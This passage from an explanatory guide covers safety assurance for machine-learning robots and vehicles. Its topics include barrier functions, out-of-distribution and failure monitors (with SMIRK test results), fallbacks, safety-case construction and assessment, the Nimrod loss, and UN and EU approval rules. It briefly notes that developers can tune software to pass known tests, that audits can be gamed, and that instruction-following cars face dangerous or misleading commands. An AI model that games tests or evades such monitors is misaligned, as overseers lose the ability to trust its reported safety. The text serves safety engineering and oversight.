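| 2 m | Braking at 0.25 m/s² or more |
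| 1 m | Braking at 1.25 m/s² or more |
| 0.75 m | Full braking only |

A larger γ would let the robot drive faster for longer and then brake harder.

The guarantee that the machine never leaves the safe region requires an accurate model of the machine and a barrier function h for which a permitted command always exists. Hobbs and colleagues describe finding a large enough safe region as the main difficulty. Parma and colleagues used barrier functions to keep a robot arm away from a person, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports their use on an F-16. But if the robot's detector misses a worker, neither the filter nor the RSS rule has the distance d it needs.

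### Checking that the input is familiar

Out-of-distribution monitors check whether the current input resembles the data used to train or test the component. For measured conditions such as light and aisle width, the robot can use Christensen and colleagues' affinity score. It continues if α(x) ≥ ζ, where α(x) is the score for the current conditions x and ζ is the calibrated threshold. Their method excludes neural networks because a learned monitor would need its own training, assurance and operational design domain (ODD).

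Engineers often use a learned monitor for images anyway, because measured conditions describe an image so incompletely. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, so the monitor rejects an image if the average squared difference between the original pixels xᵢ and the reconstructed pixels xᵢ′ exceeds a threshold θ:

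(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² > θ

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, tested such a monitor on SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if it finds one. The autoencoder, with θ set at 0.004, discards detections that look unfamiliar. This is meant to prevent needless braking for cones, pyramids and other shapes that the detector mistakes for people. Engineers who had not worked on the detector ran the verification tests.

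| Verification images | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| False detections per image (limit 0.1%) | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m (limit 7%) | 0.18% | 3.2% |

SMIRK met its limit on false detections only with the monitor, and with the monitor it still met the much looser limit on misses. But the monitor discarded 2,762 correct detections to remove 307 false ones. About half of the false detections before monitoring were of children whom the detector had located inaccurately, and braking for them would have been right.

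All the additional misses were within 50 m, where the car has the least time to stop. Of these, 2,546 were images of men, 203 of children and 13 of women, so the monitor's effect depended heavily on who was in front of the car. On the developers' own test data, the monitor had added only 20 misses within 80 m, so they had little warning of this.

SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so one mistake can prevent braking for the rest of an encounter. The autoencoder could not reliably distinguish people from other objects within 10 m, and the developers switched it off at that range.

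In simulated drives, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios but still hit two pedestrians. One ran towards the car from 20 m away while the car was travelling at 16 m/s. By the time SMIRK could brake, it was too late to avoid a collision, and braking barely reduced the car's speed. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with other objects.

Unlike a barrier function, an out-of-distribution monitor does not guarantee safety, because the learned component can still make mistakes on familiar inputs. The monitor may also reject inputs that the component would have handled correctly.

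### Detecting failures of learned robot policies

Researchers have recently developed monitors for whole robot policies, including vision-language-action models (VLAs), which follow written instructions. These monitors continually estimate whether the task is failing, because the input may look ordinary even when the robot is about to drop a cup.

*FailureSpot* (2026) calculates a failure score at each time step and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit that varies during the task. Like *SAFE* (2025), an earlier detector, it sets this limit by conformal prediction, using successful runs held out from training. A limit calibrated at 5% should cause a false alarm at some point in about 5% of successful runs, if new runs resemble those used for calibration. This calibration does not limit how many failures the detector misses.

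The experiments covered three policies. The first plans 50 actions at a time and the second plans ten, but both execute only five before planning again. The third plans and executes one action at a time. If a policy executes five actions without a new observation, a monitor that relies on its planning steps gets new information only every five actions.

*FailureSpot* tests the detector on tasks that were absent from training but sets its limit using runs from familiar tasks, so the 5% figure is not guaranteed to hold on the new tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this weakness by training and calibrating the detector with deliberately altered examples.

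*FailureSpot* measures how accurate the detector is and when it raises the alarm, since an alarm after the cup has fallen offers no protection. It measures accuracy as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failing moments that the detector flags and the share of normal moments that it does not flag. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but a detector with a high score can still raise many false alarms.

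### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 0.1% of the warehouse robot's camera images lie outside its limits. A monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of the others, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 97%. In 100,000 images:

- 100 are outside the limits, and the monitor catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 are within the limits, and the monitor raises an alarm on 999 of them.

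Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or 8.7%, which is fewer than one in eleven. In general, if p is the share of images outside the limits, s the share of those that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, the proportion of real alarms is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Because p is so small, the proportion of alarms that are real depends mostly on f. Raising s to 100% would increase that proportion only to 9.1%, whereas reducing f to 0.1% would increase it to 49%.

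At ten images a second, the 1% rate produces about 360 false alarms an hour. If each caused a ten-second stop, the stops would add up to the full hour. The manufacturer could require three alarms in a row before the robot stops, which would leave about one false stop every 28 hours if the errors were independent. However, errors often persist from one image to the next, so the real rate would be higher, and waiting for more images also slows the robot's reaction.

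Needless stops also reduce safety, because people switch off equipment that interrupts them. While Auto GCAS was in development, one test pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. To decide when the system should act, they had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Hobbs and colleagues note that far more false alarms are acceptable in a lift, because people can usually take the stairs.

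### Choosing a fallback

A fallback should end in a state where the machine can safely remain. A ground vehicle can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so it may circle in a clear area.

| Fallback | Where it suits | What must still work | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Perception is doubtful but still working | Speed control and short-range sensing | People remain within reach |
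| Stop in place | Wheeled robots and fixed arms | Brakes | The machine blocks an exit or traps someone |
| Pull over | Cars on fast roads | Steering and perception | The car hits someone on the way |
| Hand over to a person | Problems that develop slowly | The alert, the controls and the person's attention | The person reacts too late |
| Hold balance or kneel | Legged robots | Motors, power and balance control | A limb hits someone nearby |

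The more equipment a fallback needs, the fewer failures it can handle. A car whose cameras have failed cannot safely look for a place to pull over, so designers need a sequence of fallbacks that ends with one that needs very little equipment, such as braking in the lane.

The right choice also depends on the surroundings. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German project for unmanned cargo aircraft in which the monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area. This is acceptable because the route avoids populated areas, so a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone.

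Stopping partway through a task can be dangerous too. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) therefore recommends in *Physical AI Safety* that industrial robots have defined, approved exit states. Engineers should test these states by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments and comparing what it does with the plan. For the warehouse robot, the tests should cover turning, reversing and lifting a load.

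### How monitors and fallbacks fail

**A monitor can miss the same things as the component it monitors.** SMIRK's autoencoder examines only the parts of the image where the detector has found something, so it cannot detect a pedestrian the detector missed. Its developers first tried using the whole image, which worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the background outweighed the small objects they wanted to reject.

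The monitor therefore needs a different design from the detector. *GURU* (2026) describes using different designs as the established defence in nuclear plants against software faults that identical copies share. It also says that a model's estimate of its own uncertainty becomes less reliable when the data change, which is when an independent check matters most.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) propose separate guards for the environment, the component's health and its behaviour. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) also argues for combining complementary monitors, and compares them on a system that detects runways during landing. A light sensor, a camera self-test and a laser scanner can each alert the robot to problems that the detector's own output does not reveal.

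**The fallback can create a new hazard.** Auto GCAS must not pull up during a landing or while the jet is refuelling in the air. If its navigation sensors failed, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it disables itself when it detects such a fault. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over while a pedestrian was trapped underneath it. The warehouse robot could pin a worker's leg against a rack and then lock its brakes, so staff need a way to release the brakes by hand.

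**A person may take over too late.** The F-16 sounded warnings as it fell, and an instructor shouted over the radio, but the student was unconscious. Even an alert person needs time to react. If a driver takes eight seconds to look up, understand the situation and act, a car at 100 km/h travels about 220 m in that time. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to calibrate a monitor that predicts violations early enough for a test pilot to abort the manoeuvre.

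ASTM allows a person to serve as the recovery function, but under the coverage rule, that person must be able to keep the aircraft safe at every point where the complex function operates. Few people can do this after hours of watching a machine run without problems. Handing control to a person is safer when the machine also has a fallback that starts automatically if nobody responds.

### The warehouse robot's monitors

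The robot's manufacturer combines the scanner, the detector and several limits on speed (the figures are again illustrative).

| Condition | What detects it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Something in the scanner's plane is within stopping distance | Certified laser scanner | Full braking |
| A person elsewhere in the robot's path is within 3.27 m at full speed | Learned person detector | Full braking |
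| Light is between 200 and 300 lux | Light sensor | Limit of 0.5 m/s |
| Light is below 200 lux | Light sensor | Stop until it reaches 230 lux |
| Images look unlike the test data | Out-of-distribution monitor | Limit of 0.5 m/s |
| The camera or scanner fails its self-test | Certified safety controller | Stop until a person resets it |

The out-of-distribution monitor only slows the robot and never discards a detection, so it cannot cause the kind of misses that SMIRK's monitor did. False alarms also waste much less time if they slow the robot than if they stop it. Suppose the manufacturer reduces them to six an hour, a sixtieth of the rate calculated above, and each slows the robot for ten seconds. The robot then loses about 40 seconds of travel an hour. If each alarm stopped it until somebody came to reset it, which might take two minutes, it would lose 12 minutes.

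However, slowing down has to begin earlier than stopping. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and another 0.67 seconds to slow from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s. In that time, the gap to a person walking towards it shrinks by about 2.35 m. The robot then needs 1.34 m to stop, so the alarm must come while the person is at least 3.7 m away.

The coverage rule in ASTM F3269 applies to aircraft, but checking this design against it also reveals a gap. If the detector misses a worker leaning out of a well-lit rack and the image resembles the training data, no monitor reacts and nothing triggers the brakes. The extra certified sensor at chest height would close this gap.

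## Writing the safety case and judging it

Suppose the warehouse robot's manufacturer adds the certified sensor at chest height. The manufacturer now has a hazard analysis, requirements, test results and monitors, and must connect them in one argument, called the safety case. The safety case's readers include engineers who will later modify the robot and an assessor who must decide whether the argument is good enough.

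### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two common notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), use different names for much the same parts.

| Part | In GSN | In CAE | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: a statement that is either true or false | Goal | Claim | The detector misses at most one in 200 of the people who depend on it |
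| Argument: the reasoning that links a claim to its support | Strategy | Argument | The claim holds if it holds for each posture |
| Evidence: facts that support a claim directly | Solution | Evidence | Results of staged encounters |
| Context: information that fixes what a claim means | Context | Side claim or accompanying text | The table of permitted conditions |
| Assumption: a statement accepted without support | Assumption | Claim with nothing beneath it | The robot meets ten people an hour |

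In their CAE templates, Bloomfield and colleagues restrict each step of reasoning to one of five forms. One form, concretion, replaces a vague claim such as "the robot is acceptably safe" with a precise one, such as a limit of one undetected dangerous approach per million hours. Another, decomposition, splits a claim into parts, perhaps one for each hazard. Each step can have a side claim that justifies it. For example, if someone argues that the robot is safe because its designers have dealt with five hazards, the side claim is that there are no other hazards.

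GSN users can mark such places with assurance claim points, which show where the case needs a separate argument about confidence. The current version of the notation, SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), introduced these points and a way to record challenges and replies.

Diagrams can still be ambiguous. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out that GSN leaves experts to judge whether a claim needs all of its supporting claims or only one. If a claim about collisions is supported by claims about the scanner and the detector, the reader has to know whether both must work or one is enough.

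### Fitting the component's argument into the system's

AMLAS covers only the learned component. Engineers at York have a companion method, SACE, for the machine around it, which they updated in July 2026. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that the machine is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then splits it into one claim for operation inside the defined conditions and another for operation outside them. For the warehouse robot, the second claim would cover operation in an aisle where the lamps have failed, or while a worker steers the robot by hand.

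Within the defined conditions, the developers argue that they have identified the hazardous scenarios and that a "safe operating concept", a set of requirements and limits on the machine's behaviour, deals with each one. They then derive requirements for each more detailed level of the design. The robot must stop before it reaches a person, so the detector must report people at 3.27 m and the brakes must slow the robot at 1.5 m/s². At each level, the developers use evidence, a more detailed design at the level below, or both to show that they have met the requirements. They also show that they have managed any new failures the design introduces. For the detector, they build the argument using AMLAS.

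Version 1.1 mainly revises the verification stage and its argument pattern. SACE still covers only work before release and only one machine at a time, so it doesn't address what happens when several of the site's 50 robots meet in an aisle. It also assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe".

SACE describes how to build the argument, while UL 4600 lists what an argument for an autonomous vehicle must cover. The third and current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added self-driving trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains. The standard concentrates on the quality of the safety argument and contains no pass mark for a vehicle. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* notes that UL 4600 "is not a test".

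The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), came with long lists of prompts for cars and light delivery vehicles. Many also apply to other machines, but the lists were not meant to cover those machines fully. The robot's manufacturer could use the prompts to find gaps in its safety case, but would have to add its own prompts about racks, pallets and forklifts.

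### One branch for the warehouse robot

The branch below covers collisions and uses illustrative figures. The manufacturer allows one undetected dangerous approach per million hours, and divides that allowance equally between broken parts and failures to detect people.

1. **Top claim.** The robot is acceptably safe to carry goods in this warehouse, within its operating envelope.
2. **Split by hazard.** The robot could hit someone, drop its load, or pin someone when it stops. Each hazard has its own claim, and a side claim states that the list is complete.
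3. **Collision claim.** The robot makes at most one undetected dangerous approach per million hours.
4. **Detector claim.** Among people in the robot's path whom the scanner and the chest-height sensor both miss, the detector fails to report at most one in 200 before the gap falls below 3.27 m. This holds separately for leaning, bending and kneeling.
5. **Test evidence.** A separate team staged 600 such encounters for each posture, with 600 different people, and the released version of the detector reported everyone in time.
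6. **Monitor claim.** The robot slows or stops when the light level, the images or a self-test indicate that it may be outside the tested conditions. The evidence comes from trials in which engineers dimmed the lamps, covered the lens and unplugged sensors.

With ten encounters an hour, one in 100,000 of them depending on the detector, and the detector missing one in 200 of those, missed people account for one undetected dangerous approach every two million hours, which is half the allowance. This result rests on several assumptions, any of which could be false.

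| Assumption | What would defeat it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One encounter in 100,000 depends on the detector | The site moves popular goods to the lowest shelves, and the share doubles | The total rises to 1.5 undetected dangerous approaches per million hours |
| The volunteers resembled the workers | The volunteers wore new vests, while the workers' vests are faded | The 600 encounters no longer support the limit |
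| The robot brakes at 1.5 m/s² | A wet floor halves the braking | The robot needs 5.62 m to stop safely instead of 3.27 m |
| The detector is the version the team tested | A supplier changes the camera's software | The test results may no longer apply |

The first assumption is the hardest to support. To show it directly, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 ordinary encounters in which nobody depended on the detector, which would take the fleet nearly four months. It could instead stage 300 encounters with people the scanner misses, to show that the chest-height sensor misses at most one in 100 of them. But it would then rely on its earlier estimate of how often the scanner misses someone in the robot's path.

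### How an assessor checks the case

An assessor should look for hazards before reading the manufacturer's list, because it is hard to think of others afterwards. Accident records, a day in the warehouse and conversations with the people who pick goods are useful sources. The assessor might notice, for instance, that a stopped robot can block a fire exit. If the list omits a hazard, the safety case's top claim can be false even if all the claims supporting it are true.

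The assessor then checks the reasoning. For each step, the assessor supposes that all the supporting claims are true and asks whether the claim above could still be false. The robot's branch fails this check because the detector could report a worker in time, but a programming error could keep the braking software from acting on the report. The allowance covers broken parts and missed people but not programming errors, so the manufacturer has to add a claim about the software.

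The assessor then lists possible defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or its support might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log that shows the detector missing several kneeling workers. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim, as the volunteers' new vests do. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in the current wind. A possible defeater is unexpected turbulence higher up. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) require developers to refute every defeater or show that the risk it leaves is negligible.

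Developers should also keep a record of the defeaters they have answered, as *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends, so that later reviewers can check the answers when the machine or site changes. Gohar and colleagues drew on 46 papers to write 16 criteria for these records, including that they state who raised the doubt, where it applies, how the developers responded and what risk remains. They warn that without such records, companies can game an audit and project false confidence.

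An assessor can check whether the evidence matches the operational design domain (ODD) by comparing the permitted conditions with the test conditions. If the ODD permits operation at 200 lux but the team staged all 600 encounters at 500 lux, the evidence covers only the well-lit part of the ODD. Safety cases often leave out the details needed for this check. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of 112 studies, found that many types of safety case do not specify how independent, recent or reproducible the evidence should be, or how much it should cover.

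Independence matters for both people and evidence. The assessor needs to know whether the developers chose the volunteers, and whether the manufacturer could replace an assessor who rejects the safety case. UL 4600 does not require a company to hire an outside assessor, according to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. If a simulation and a camera test use the same recorded scenes, they provide less support than two independent tests would.

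### Stating confidence in words or numbers

Assessors often express their confidence in words such as "high" or "adequate". Words can cover considerations that are hard to measure, but people interpret them differently. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. Numbers can also mislead. Before the Space Shuttle Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

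The simplest way to calculate confidence in a claim is to multiply the probabilities that its supporting claims are true. If a claim needs ten independent supporting claims and the assessor is 95% sure of each, the result is about 60%. If the supporting claims may be related, a more cautious method adds up the doubts, which leaves 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby once proposed both methods but no longer recommend them for general use, because they always give a low result for a large argument, whatever its content. For example, a second, different test of the same property should raise confidence in it, but counting that test as another supporting claim lowers the result.

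Averaging has the opposite fault. If nineteen claims have 99% confidence and one has 1%, the average is 94%, even if the weak claim is that the brakes work. The average also depends on how the author divides the argument. One claim at 95% and another at 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that each smaller claim would have less evidence and so deserve less confidence.

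In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published methods and found counterexamples to nine. In one counterexample, cutting the confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered the calculated confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. The only direct evidence that the methods worked was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts.

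Bloomfield and Rushby answer that assessors should calculate confidence only after they have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters. A case with almost no confidence in its hazard list would fail the first check. Their method also multiplies by the confidence in the side claim that the list is complete, so 90% confidence in the hazard claims and 85% in the side claim give 76.5%. This removes the counterexample, but the inputs are still personal judgements.

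Herd and colleagues keep doubt separate from disbelief. With r items of evidence for a claim and s against it, they calculate

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

and then combine the results up the tree. In their worked example, three pieces of evidence with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give the top claim a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Perfect evidence would raise the belief only to 0.86, because they allow for some doubt about each step of reasoning. Several of their formulas assume independent evidence, and they acknowledge that this is often untrue, for instance when several metrics come from one dataset.

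Assessors who use such a formula also need to be careful about what they count as evidence. If the robot's detector missed six people in 600 encounters and the assessor counted each encounter as evidence for or against the detector claim, the formula would give a belief of 98.7% even though the observed miss rate was twice the limit.

Numbers are more useful for working out how much an error in the argument would matter. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

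R = P × R_ok + (1 − P) × R_wrong

where P is the confidence that the argument is correct, R_ok the risk if it is and R_wrong the risk if it isn't. Suppose the robot makes one undetected dangerous approach per million hours if its safety case is correct and 100 if it is wrong. At 95% confidence, the expected rate is about six per million hours, and at 99% it is still about two. The manufacturer may therefore reduce the expected risk more by checking its argument than by improving the detector.

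### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

A passenger can tell a driving system built on a vision-language-action model (VLA) to do something dangerous, a hazard the warehouse robot doesn't have. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a research system that drives using camera images, follows instructions and comments on its driving.

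They began with a standard automotive hazard analysis. They listed five functions, including reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection, and considered what would happen in each situation if a function failed. They added "safe events", which describe the expected result when the vehicle follows a safe instruction. They used this analysis to write two reusable GSN patterns, one to argue that a vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and one to argue that it accepts safe ones.

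The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but its stated context is the CARLA driving simulator, with a camera as the sensor and vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. The method takes its evidence from the system's documentation and outputs. Even if every supporting claim is true, the case supports a claim about driving in CARLA, not on public roads, where people react to the car and to each other.

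The reasoning has gaps too. Yu and colleagues emphasise that the safety of an instruction depends on the situation. "Overtake" may be safe now and dangerous two seconds later, so a list of nine situations can only be a start. They justify the claim about accepting safe instructions partly by the need to avoid penalty points in the simulator. That is not a safety reason, although a car that ignored "stop" could hurt someone.

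They leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions, conflicting perceptions and the handling of uncertainty to future work. A case for a real vehicle would have to cover all of these and include a measured rate at which the vehicle obeys dangerous instructions. By the formula used for the robot's detector, supporting a limit of one in 1,000 on that rate would take about 3,000 independent dangerous instructions without a failure. Rewordings of the same instruction would not count as independent.

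### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000.

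The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork (passages reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, later described a culture of "paper safety", with overlong documents, obscure language, routine outsourcing and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. The inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

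Confirmation bias is the deeper problem. People whose job is to show that a machine is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and a well-drawn tree of claims can make weak evidence look convincing. As a remedy, *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends actively searching for defeaters, including "counter-cases" meant to show that the claim is false. This should help if the people searching have the time and authority to hold up a release, but it can also become a formality. Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested their cards with users.

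Defenders of safety cases blame bad practice for their failures. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Lord Cullen, who led a British rail inquiry, as saying that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". The Nimrod inquiry partly supports this view, since it concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss. But the Nimrod's safety case had years of work, a large budget and an independent adviser, so these are not enough to ensure good practice.

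There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Graydon and Holloway report that British operators who had to write them also had to assess risks, adopt safety management plans and commission independent audits. If accidents fell, it would have been hard to tell how much the written argument contributed. Research on new methods mostly offers worked examples. For example, Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two systems, and Yu and colleagues analysed only one.

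### Safety cases compared with checklists

The main alternative is a prescriptive standard, which lists what developers must do. For the most demanding level of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives, 33 of which require independence. Level D has 26, five of which require independence. An auditor can quickly check a product against such a list and compare it with other products, and developers cannot use a persuasive argument to avoid a required test.

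Britain turned to safety cases because of problems with prescriptive rules. According to Graydon and Holloway, a government committee found in the 1970s that the rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Paper compliance was therefore already a problem under those rules, decades before the Nimrod inquiry.

A prescriptive standard also depends on an argument that the listed measures make a product safe, but Adler and Klaes point out that this argument stays implicit. Auditors can confirm that a company has taken every measure without noticing that an assumption behind the list no longer holds. One such assumption is that safety functions are fairly simple, which is true of the robot's scanner but not of its person detector.

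The robot's manufacturer can use both approaches. A checklist works well for the scanner, the brakes and the wiring because established standards cover them. No list of measures is known to be sufficient for the detector, so the manufacturer has to make its own argument for that part of the case.

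## Getting approval from regulators

The warehouse robot's manufacturer now has a safety case that an assessor has checked. Whether anyone else must examine it before the robot goes on sale depends on the kind of machine and the country.

### Standards and legal requirements

A standard is a technical document that experts agree on through a body such as ISO. Companies can choose whether to follow it, unless a law or contract requires it. UL 4600 and AMLAS are voluntary in this sense. A legal requirement binds everyone who sells the product, but legislators usually keep it broad. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* explains that EU machinery law sets mandatory safety requirements and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write.

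Once the EU publishes the reference of a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show another way that the machine meets those requirements.

A standard can also require less than the law does, so a manufacturer can follow it and still break the law. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), draft minutes from April, records France's formal objection to the harmonised standard for ride-on lawnmowers, based on accidents in which the mowers overturned. France also argued that a draft revision of ISO 12100 would accept alternatives to physical guards where the law requires guards. The Commission and the standards bodies are now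 reviewing about 670 machinery standards for use under the EU's new machinery law. Where a standard does not cover new requirements, such as those on AI, the Commission will restrict the presumption that a machine meeting the standard complies with the law.

### Road vehicles: the UN rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which a national authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other member countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. The GTR takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law.

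Regulation No. 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object within six months of the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives an expected date of about a month after adoption for the rules, which is too early for this regulation.

The rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the evidence a manufacturer must provide under the GTR. Regulation No. 185 requires much the same evidence.

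| Evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Description of the operational design domain (ODD) | The conditions in which each driving feature may operate |
| Safety management system | The company's processes for controlling risk, from design until the vehicles leave service |
| Tests | Simulation, track tests and driving on public roads, with evidence that the simulator is credible |
| Safety case | The argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk |
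| In-service monitoring and reporting | How the vehicles perform after release |
| Data storage | Safety-relevant data that the vehicle records for later investigation |

Vehicle regulations have traditionally prescribed a test and a limit, such as a maximum braking distance. The co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the new rules depend less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft global technical regulation. Regulators can audit the manufacturer, ask for demonstrations or require more tests if the evidence doesn't convince them.

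There are good reasons to assess a safety case rather than rely on track tests alone. Track tests cannot demonstrate very low death rates, and a developer who knows the tests in advance can tune the software to pass them. But two authorities can disagree about the same safety case, while a fixed test gives much the same result in every country. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer could take its safety case to the more lenient authority, and other countries would then recognise the approval. Switzerland asked in January whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it.

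Authorities will also have to apply the regulation before they have agreed on how to interpret it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that the forum may adopt its guidance in March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 could enter into force. Two British papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs identify further problems. One, from September, finds that the regulation sets some requirements without giving authorities a way to assess them, and includes some assessments that match no requirement. The other considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. A supplier would then not have to repeat the assessment for every model that uses its system, but it could be unclear who is legally responsible, and the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker.

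In October, Japan raised the harder problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to choosing a manoeuvre. Investigators may be unable to see how such a system reached a decision, reproduce a failure or find the cause of an accident. The safety case is also harder to write. The warehouse robot's manufacturer can set a miss rate for the person detector because the detector is a separate part with its own output, but an end-to-end model may have no such part. Japan proposes to identify the issues before deciding whether these systems need their own requirements.

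### Who approves a driverless vehicle

In the EU, national authorities already approve fully automated vehicles under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, which sets the indicative limit of one death in ten million hours. Britain belongs to the 1958 agreement, but a vehicle also needs authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 before it may legally drive itself there. The British government has not yet settled the safety principles that will guide these authorisation decisions.

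The United States has no equivalent federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the road safety agency NHTSA can act afterwards if it finds a defect. American officials supported the GTR and said in January that they intended to publish the draft for public comment. NHTSA's current work on driving systems is voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, safety management systems and testing. The agency opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026. An American company may therefore write much the same documents as a European one, but without needing a federal official to accept them before its vehicles drive.

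China has gone further towards binding rules. Its representative told the UN group in January that China's national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions to suit its regulatory system. A manufacturer that satisfies the GTR could therefore still fail to meet China's requirements.

### Machinery in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the assessment itself, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Annex I lists the exceptions. Products in Part A always need a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. Products in Part B need one only if the manufacturer has not fully applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

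Part A has six categories. The European Parliament's list of them includes vehicle lifts, cartridge-operated fixing tools and safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another category covers machines that have such a system built in. The Commission can put a product in Part A only if it finds that the product presents a serious potential risk and meets at least one further condition. The possible conditions include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in the methods for assessing a new technology's risks, both of which fit machine learning well.

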